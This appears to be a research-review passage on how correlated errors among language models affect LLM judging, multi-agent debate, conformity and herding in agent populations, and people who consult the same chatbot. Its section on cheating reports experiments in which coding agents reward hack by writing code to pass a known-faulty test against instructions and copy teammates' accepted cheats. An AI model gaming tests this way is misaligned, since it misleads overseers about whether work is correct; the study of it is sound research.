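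The critics' own data also show strong concentration. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The rest were spread over many images, so the critics dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of the answers as forming two groups. The answers varied more when the prompt asked for variety.

Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so neither shows whether people's answers would have varied more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

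### How shared mistakes inflate grades

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment of what is correct, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

In the simplest case, the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. The graded model's score then exceeds its true accuracy by

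share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong.

The two models from the earlier table were each right 60% of the time. They were both right on 50% of questions, and in the first case they gave the same wrong answer on another 20%. If one model grades the other against its own answers, the score is 70%, 10 points too high. If their wrong answers had never matched, the score would have been 50%, 10 points too low.

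Kim and colleagues graded the leaderboard models in this way, using the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They scored more accurate models too low, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had made a mistake themselves. Together, these errors make weak and strong models look closer in ability than they are.

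Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

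All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce much of the effect without any such preference, but a judge might also favour a familiar writing style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't prove that similarity raises scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

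Many leaderboards exclude the judge's own answers from the ranking, but this doesn't fully prevent favouritism because models from other companies can share the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers, since the size of the error depends on both.

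## What debate between models does to their answers

A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the models share, but debate might, because a model that reads another's reasoning may find a flaw in it or in its own. Debate could also spread mistakes, since each final answer depends partly on what the other models wrote.

### Separating the vote from the talking

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard debate procedure in 2023. The participants, called agents, can be copies of one model or different models.

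1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own answer and the other agents' answers and explanations.
3. Using these as advice, it gives an updated answer.
4. After a fixed number of such rounds, often two or three, a program takes the most common final answer.

According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Du and colleagues reported that debate improved GPT-3.5's arithmetic, reasoning and biographies. But the final vote would usually help even if the agents had never read one another's answers, so the benefit of debate is only the difference in accuracy between a vote on the final answers and a vote on the first-round answers.

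Choi, Zhu and Li measured this difference in *Debate or Vote* (2025), using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The debates below lasted two rounds, and every agent read all the others' answers.

| Percent right | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven benchmarks | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
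| Average of the other five | 67.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven benchmarks | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Arithmetic | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School mathematics | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Average of the other five | 57.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

Voting without debate scored almost five points higher than a single Qwen agent, but two rounds of debate reduced that gain by three points. The Qwen agents' average score from voting fell to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five, both below a single agent's score.

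Most of the vote's lead over debate came from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, debate scored slightly higher than the vote with Qwen and slightly lower with Llama. With only 126 to 300 questions per benchmark, neither difference is strong evidence for either method.

Voting helps most when errors are random slips. If five Qwen agents had made independent errors in arithmetic, at least three would have been right on 95% of questions. The vote did better than that, because wrong numbers rarely match, so two right answers can be enough to win. Copies of a model that lack the same medical knowledge tend to fail together. On medical questions, one agent scored 78.7%. Independent errors would have raised the majority to about 93%, but the vote reached only 79.4%.

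Some of the gains in earlier debate studies may have come from how programs extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's method of extracting final answers from agents' text, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier method had marked many correct answers wrong. With three GPT-4 agents, two-round debate and voting scored within about a percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks tested.

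### Why debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, every agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

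Suppose five copies all start with counts of 3 to 2. If c of their five answers are right, each agent's new belief in the right answer is

(3 + c) / (5 + 5).

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

Each answer is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five are right, and the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. Any one round can raise or lower the belief by chance, but the average stays at 0.6 however many rounds follow. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

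The majority vote can still get worse, because debate in this model makes the agents somewhat less independent and has no offsetting benefit. Before the exchange, the five agents answer independently and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Afterward, they have all read the same five answers, so their beliefs have all moved in the same direction. Their errors now have a correlation of 0.05, and the majority is right only 66.7% of the time.

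The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds for copies that all read one another, but it can fail for copies arranged in a ring that read only their neighbours. Different models' individual beliefs can also drift, although their pooled belief stays the same on average if they all read one another and their counts add up to the same total.

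A more important assumption in the updating rule is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a right answer influences them no more than a wrong one. If agents could recognise good arguments, right answers would have more influence and the average belief in the right answer would rise. The theorem therefore can't show that explanations make no difference, because it assumes this.

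Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds of debate. The Qwen agents' accuracy did stay at 80% in medicine, but it fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic. The largest losses came at the start, although the theorem predicts no such loss. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of arithmetic questions correctly, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first round and 49% in the second. In school mathematics, accuracy fell from 87% for one agent to 77% in the first round and 73% in the second.

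Agents copying one another's mistakes is probably not the main reason that accuracy fell in arithmetic. Agents that copied would have agreed on wrong answers, and the vote would have been little better than the average agent. But after two rounds the vote was right on 76% of questions, so the wrong answers must have differed from one another. Another possible explanation is that each agent had to deal with the other solutions within a limit of 512 tokens (pieces of text), and some may have calculated carelessly or run out of space, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment is good evidence that debate among copies of a model adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that exchanging reasons does harm.

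The researchers also tried to make right answers more influential. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the Qwen agents' average accuracy rose to about 83%, which shows how much debate could improve accuracy if agents knew when to keep their answers. They also tested two rules that don't need the key and that keep agents closer to the previous round's majority. The better rule reached 76.3% after two rounds, still slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

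### Right answers that agents abandon

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) debate in all ten possible groups of three, including groups with more than one copy of a model. They compared each group's vote before and after debate on three benchmarks. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons and raised it in nine. All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after debating.

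Many of these changes were no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The clearest loss was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. The group with one agent of each kind gained the most, rising from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. Telling agents to maximise a payoff they would receive only for correct answers did not reduce the harmful changes. This instruction was only a sentence in the prompt, so it is a much weaker test than paying people for accuracy.

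Conformity would explain this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Agents may change their answers when asked again, even if they see nothing new. An agent that no other agent agrees with may also be less sure of its answer than one that others agree with.

### Which changes are conformity

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then reconsidered its answer three times, once with no new information, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasons. Each run started from the copy's first-round answer, so what it saw in one run didn't affect its other runs.

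Each of the 5,200 cases was one agent answering one question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer without seeing any other agent's answer. In 29% of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer when it saw the other answers alone. In a further 487, it switched only when it also saw the reasons.

| When the agent changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
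|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Only after also seeing their reasons | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

The middle row comes closest to conformity because these agents switched without seeing any argument. But the answers of four other agents are some evidence, so following them can be sensible. Counting every answer that changed after agents saw the others' answers would have given a much higher figure, 47%, but many of those changes had nothing to do with the group.

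Reasons did not help agents tell right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, harmful changes slightly outnumbered corrections. About half of the agents that started wrong, and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, had no right answer among the other four agents. Agents that started wrong switched to the right answer 33% of the time when at least one other agent had it, and agents that started right switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many others supported the agent's own answer.

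On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% after they read answers and reasons. The accuracy of the group's vote over all 4,900 questions rose from 76.2% to 77.35% in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading answers and reasons corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, so it did not improve the vote overall. It also used 57% more tokens.

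Models can be more likely to adopt a wrong answer when they also see an argument for it. Researchers showed GPT-4o one wrong answer from another agent in each of 500 cases where it had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time without an argument and 87% of the time with a plausible one. The same arguments raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. One would expect lower rates in ordinary debates, because the researchers chose these cases for susceptibility.

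Discouraging conformity did not detectably improve the agents' accuracy. The researchers identified the agents most likely to switch answers and gave them a prompt that encouraged independence. The agents made fewer harmful changes, but also fewer corrections.

### What remains when an agent gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal processing of four models as they gave in to a unanimous majority. The questions took two steps to answer, such as which country contains the city where a certain person was born. The model first answered correctly by itself. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong country, and the model answered again. Nobody named the birth city, so any trace of it had to come from the model's own processing.

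The researchers looked for such traces with the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. They checked whether the correct city ranked among the top 100 words or word pieces more often than an unrelated city did. A score of 0 means the correct city ranked there no more often than the unrelated one, and 1 is the highest possible score. They repeated the test with the model's own earlier answer hidden from it.

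| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace of the original premise, visible | Trace of the original premise, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The last two columns cover only the cases in which the model switched to the majority's answer. With their earlier answers hidden, all the models still represented the original premise while stating that answer. They could not have read the premise from their earlier replies, so they must have worked it out from the question.

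A model can represent a premise without believing it. It might work out the city automatically while reading the question and then not use it. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the internal direction for the original city brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated city. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The evidence that the lost answer was still recoverable is therefore limited to the Qwen models.

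An agent can therefore state agreement with an answer despite a hidden premise that contradicts it, and counting the agents that switched to an answer overstates its support. But the traces don't yet offer a better way to vote. In all four models, when three copies debated freely, a vote based on their internal states after the first round was less accurate than a vote on their stated answers. The tracing method also works only for facts a model can already complete correctly, which were 3% to 9% of the facts tested.

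### Hiding who said what

Delphi surveys hide experts' names to reduce deference. In a debate between models, the most important label may be the one that shows an agent which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using copies of one model that each read one other copy's answer.

When two copies of a model disagree, neither is better informed on average, so an unbiased agent should switch to the other's answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched 80% of the time and kept its own answer 19% of the time. When it saw both answers without being told which was its own, it switched 51% of the time and kept its own 49% of the time. Across five models and four benchmarks, labeling whose answer was whose shifted agents toward the other's answer in 18 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs and toward their own in two.

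With the labels removed in the same medical test, Qwen abandoned right answers for the other agent's wrong ones 64% less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 15% less often. Copies of the same model are equally likely to be on the right or wrong side of a disagreement, so this change should make the average agent more accurate. It may not improve the final vote, because Hao and colleagues found that individual gains cancelled out at the level of the group.

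Leaving an agent's own answer unlabelled is different from removing it. When Ni and Zou hid the earlier answer, three of their four models deferred more often, while the fourth, Llama, deferred less. A designer who wants to reduce deference should probably keep every answer visible but remove the names, then check the effect on the model being used.

### Deliberation among different models

The most favourable evidence comes from groups of different models. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, three small models from different companies, into a simulated chatroom based on their experiments with people. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, in random order, and tried to agree. They saw one another's opening answers only if a model mentioned them in the chat.

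In the estimation study, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated the number of plastic disks in each, which ranged from 38 to 589. The average of a group's three opening estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the estimate the group agreed on was typically off by a factor of about 2.5. When the models answered privately again after the discussion, their individual estimates were at least as accurate as the agreed ones for all 14 photographs.

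In the peer-review study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Half had earned an oral presentation and half had been rejected. The ratings the models agreed on predicted the conference's decisions slightly better than the averages of their opening ratings did. Those decisions are an imperfect measure of quality.

In the football study, models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup. They had no news or search tools, so they could not have known the results. Forecasts from groups that talked were more accurate than averaged separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 questions. They were about as accurate as prices on the betting market Polymarket, although 44 events are too few to rule out a modest difference. In another study, discussion made the models better at detecting sabotage by an AI agent in 19 of 25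 cases.

The researchers also tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jars and on 20 of the papers. For each of the three models, the group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its opening answers. The copies exchanged messages under the same rules as the mixed groups, so extra time to think can't by itself explain why the mixed groups improved.

In all three main studies, the averaged answers of a single model were still more accurate than the mixed group's. The best model was Gemini for the jars and the football, and Claude for the papers. Gemini was among the weaker models on the papers, so its success with the jars would not have predicted its rank there. An organiser who has no test questions from the same field for choosing a model may therefore do better with the group.

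Different models don't always agree after a debate, and those that hold out are sometimes right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds without requiring them to agree. The models ended two against one on 39% of the questions, and the lone model was right in a quarter of those splits. The majority vote scored 74.3%, and siding with the lone model whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%. Asking another language model to read the debate and choose a side gave worse results than the vote.

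### What could reconcile the results

Copies of one model can learn little from one another. They differ mainly by chance, voting already removes many of their random errors, and debate can't supply knowledge that all of them lack. This fits the results for copies in nearly all the studies above. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* similarly concludes from earlier research that debate among copies often fails to beat voting with the same amount of computing, and that the most consistent reason for gains is the use of different models.

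A mixed group can improve without producing any new insight. If the weaker models move toward the strongest one, the group's answer gets better, just as an average of human estimates does when the more accurate people revise less. That would explain why the mixed groups beat their averages but not their best member. A group of equally accurate copies can't improve this way because it has no better member to follow.

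The same influence can also make answers worse. The models in Wynn and colleagues' groups differed widely in ability. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 83% alone and Mistral 34%, so the strongest model was often reading bad arguments, sometimes from a majority. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues chose models of comparable capability. Their agents also had to argue briefly and reach agreement, instead of reading finished explanations and updating their answers.

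The studies also differ in what they compare debate with. A vote ignores a lone wrong answer, whereas an average includes part of it, so discussion has more to correct when the alternative is an average. Averaging probabilities also tends to produce cautious forecasts. A group that settles on a bolder probability will score better when favourites usually win, as they did in 35 of the 44 football events. A better formula for combining the forecasts might therefore achieve some of the gain without discussion.

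Mixing different models can also improve a plain vote. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), votes by three different models scored 93.4%, 88.3% and 68.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 91.2%, 86.7% and 66.3% for votes by five copies of a Qwen model. So if a mixed debate beats a debate among copies, the choice of models may explain the lead. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each mixed group's agreed answer with the average of the same group's opening answers.

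They did not test whether the three models would improve as much by reconsidering alone, which was enough to match the full gain from debate for Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o. The lack of improvement among copies that exchanged answers suggests that reconsidering alone would not be enough for a mixed group, but a direct test would be better. Three different models could answer, then reconsider either alone or together, with the same amount of computing in each case. The test should include larger models, since most of these experiments used small or older ones, and should score both a vote and an average.

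## Herding in large populations of AI agents

In a debate, a few agents read one another's full answers, but in many larger systems, agents act one after another and each sees only a trace of what earlier agents did, such as a count of recommendations, a ranked list or a shared file of finished work. Each agent's output then changes what the next one sees, so a few early choices can shape thousands of later ones, as in an information cascade.

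### A Music Lab for language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiments with 13 language models in place of human listeners. They generated 48 new songs, so that the models were unlikely to have learned in training how popular any song was, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a run of one model with a persona that specified an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent picked four of the 48 titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the songs to recommend.

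For each model, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the song titles in random order. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents also saw how often earlier agents in the same world had recommended each song. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, agents saw these counts with the most recommended songs listed first. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

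The counts could influence both which lyrics an agent chose to read and which songs it then recommended. A song that no agent opened could not gain recommendations, however good its lyrics were.

### Distance from independent choices and unpredictability

The researchers measured how far each world's results were from the independent ones. If p_i is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with counts, and q_i is its share in the independent world, the distance is

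D = sum over all songs of p_i × log(p_i / q_i),

which is 0 when all the shares are the same. They also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind.

Suppose there are four songs, and each gets 25% of the recommendations in the independent world. In two worlds with visible counts, one song gets 70% and the others get 10% each. Both worlds are equally far from the independent one (D = 0.45, with natural logarithms). If the same song won in both worlds, unpredictability is zero. If different songs won, two songs' shares differ by 60 points between the worlds and the other two songs' shares are the same, so unpredictability is 30 points. High unpredictability is the sign that early luck decided the result.

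The third measure, self-correction, compares a world's earlier and later choices with the independent ranking. The researchers also calculated all three measures for the human Music Lab data.

### What visible counts did

Visible counts moved all 13 models away from their independent choices. On average, the models moved about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, moved less than the other models, which moved 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

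The unpredictability figures imply that, on average, only about 7% of the recommendations would have had to move to different songs to make two random halves of a model's independent world identical. For two strong-influence worlds running on the same model, 57% would have had to move. Reasoning models were about half as unpredictable as the others and only modestly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

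The researchers also compared each song's later popularity with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world.

| Correlation of songs' shares | Humans | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the independent world, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| With the independent world, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 with all later choices, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
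| First 30 with all later choices, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For most models, early choices predicted later ones better than choices in the independent world did. This suggests that the agents influenced one another, because if they had simply liked the same songs, the independent choices would have predicted the later ones about as well. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the first 30 agents' choices correlated with later ones at 0.998, while the independent choices correlated with the final shares at only 0.118. The recommendations of 720 such agents contain little more information than those of the first 30, who had already influenced one another.

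The models did not correct themselves as reliably as the human listeners had. Some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a slower correction is still possible.

### More capable models

The researchers compared these results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. Higher-scoring models diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Unpredictability relative to each model's independent world also fell as scores rose.

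General ability and reasoning are hard to separate with only 13 models, because the reasoning models scored 32 on average and the others 11. Two of the reasoning models, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, scored 19. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model, including two with higher scores, but GPT-5 nano did not. Neither ability nor reasoning therefore explains the results for every model.

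Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one. They warn that harder tasks, persuasive messages or rewards for agreement could increase herding.

### How far the human comparison holds

The human participants listened to songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites. The agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The researchers therefore treat the human results as only a rough benchmark.

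The distance measure also depends on how unequal the independent choices were, and the models' choices were much more unequal than people's. A song that rises from 0.1% to 10% of recommendations adds almost three times as much to D as one that rises from 2% to 10%. Part of the ninefold gap may therefore reflect this greater inequality. It can't explain why non-reasoning models diverged more than reasoning models, because the non-reasoning models' independent choices were less unequal.

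Another difference probably has the opposite effect. When songs were listed in random order, people strongly favoured those near the top, while most models hardly did. Favouring the top of the list therefore probably explains a larger share of herding under strong influence in people than in models.

Real platforms have similar feedback but lack an independent world for comparison. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, votes can determine how high a post appears. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and found that a few attracted very many comments while most attracted few. Either herding or large differences in quality could produce that pattern.

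### When a majority lasts

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied when a population of agents keeps a majority opinion that it would not have formed from an even start. One agent at a time saw everyone else's opinions and chose between two positions, A and B. If m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, the probability of choosing A was close to

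½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own leaning toward A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and a slight leaning toward A (h = 0.1), an agent chooses A 60% of the time when opinions are evenly split, so the group drifts toward A. But if 95% of the group hold B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, and the majority for B persists. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.5, an agent facing the same majority chooses A 17% of the time. That is more than the 5% who hold A, so support for A grows and the group eventually switches.

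For one model, Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 opinion pairs fell in the range where a population can get stuck. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a population of 50, and the majority they created remained after they left. The study shows that a population's opinion can depend on its history. It does not show that the population's judgments become less accurate, because many of the opinion pairs concern questions with no correct answer.

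### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also copy one another's conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't complete. Agents that passed the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

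Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of this gap may come from the problems, since agents are more likely to have cheating teammates on a problem where cheating is easy. The experiments in which Vaid planted the entries are better evidence of influence. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% on gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1. The 44% was probably high because agents were told in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, being told this was enough to make 30 of 68 single agents cheat.

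Agents that see an accepted cheat may take it as permission, but they also learn from it how to cheat. When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Withholding permission therefore reduces copying but doesn't prevent it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison has the same weakness as the team comparison, because easy opportunities to cheat can produce clusters of cheaters. When the networks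 moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spread between agents, but in its tests an earlier Claude model copied the cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did. One developer's models are therefore not reliably safer than another's.

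### Independence in conduct

Copying an earlier answer can be sensible, because the answer is evidence about what is true. A teammate's cheating is at most evidence that nobody enforces the rule against cheating. It is not evidence that cheating is allowed, since every agent had the rule in its own instructions.

Pooling also offers less protection against shared misconduct than against shared mistakes. Other voters can outvote a wrong answer, but a forbidden action can do harm even if every other agent behaves well. Having agents check one another works best if they don't all misbehave together. If four agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all four cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. If the first cheats 7% of the time and each of the others copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time, all four cheat about once in 17 tasks.

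The first figure is optimistic even for agents that work separately, because copies of a model often act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their code branches the same name.

This makes real incidents hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have misbehaved without it.

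### Designing against herding

Hiding popularity counts was the most reliable protection against herding in the song experiment, since a model's independent choices were nearly the same in both halves of its population. A system that needs popularity counts could collect a first batch of choices before showing them, as Banerjee proposed for people. Showing songs in random order helped less. Sorting them by popularity increased the average distance from independent choices by 65%, but every model diverged even when the order was random. Having agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the distance by 37% under strong influence.

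Designers can also divide a population into groups that don't see one another's choices, so that early leads gained by luck partly cancel when the designer combines the results. Agents that work separately can complement agents that communicate. When Anthropic had a team of 45 agents look for software flaws, the team found 266. Agents working separately on a narrower search found 21, only 12 of which the team also found.

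The best group size is uncertain. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes don't change in proportion to group size. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how often agents on one small model shared a post that some of their contacts had shared. Agents shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Designers therefore need to test agents with the number of contacts they will have in use. Denser connections led to more confident wrong answers in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

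That study also found that groups of different models converged more slowly than groups of one model. Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixed populations, and other evidence on such populations is indirect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed models seven identical wrong answers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when it had no label and 6.9% when the label attributed it to another model family. The difference largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

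Mixing models may also lead the population to follow its most assertive model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that larger models steered smaller ones from the same family, even on questions with no correct answer.

For shared work, Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the label is applied. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the same cheat was already marked as accepted. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading.

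## What happens to independence when people consult the same AI models

People who never see one another's answers can still make the same mistake if they each ask the same chatbot. Two survey respondents might each paste a question about AI timelines into ChatGPT and move their estimates toward its answer. Any error in the model's answer then enters both estimates. This influence is harder to detect than deference to a well-known forecaster, because nobody else sees the conversations.

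### How one adviser affects a panel

Suppose a hundred panellists estimate probabilities, and their errors are unrelated and typically 20 percentage points. A chatbot's estimates typically miss by 15 points, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Anyone who consults it moves halfway to its answer. If a share f of the panel does so, the error of the panel's average has variance

(f/2)² × 15² + (1 − ¾f) × 20²/100.

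The first term, which comes from the chatbot's error, doesn't shrink as the panel grows.

| Share who consult | Typical individual error (points) | Typical error of the average (points) | Unaided panellists with an equally accurate average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 19.4 | 2.1 | 94 |
| 25% | 18.4 | 2.6 | 59 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 4.1 | 24 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 7.6 | 7 |

When people consult the same chatbot, each person becomes more accurate but the average of their answers becomes less accurate, as happens when people defer to a widely read report. The harm is small if only a small share of people use the chatbot, because its contribution to the average's squared error grows with the square of that share.

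Real panellists share some error before they consult anything. If their own errors correlate at 0.2, their average misses by 9.1 points without the chatbot and 8.8 points when everyone uses it. But if the chatbot's own 15-point error includes the panel's shared error, the average misses by 10.8 points when everyone uses it. The effect of sharing a chatbot therefore depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the panellists.

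### Three models and the Metaculus crowd

Theodor Spiro, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such effects among forecasters on Metaculus. He first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community forecast.

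The correlation overstates how similar the models' mistakes were. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so all forecasters' errors on a question include the same unpredictable part of the outcome. If two people forecast fair coin tosses, and their forecasts miss 50% by about 10 points independently of each other, their errors still correlate at 0.96.

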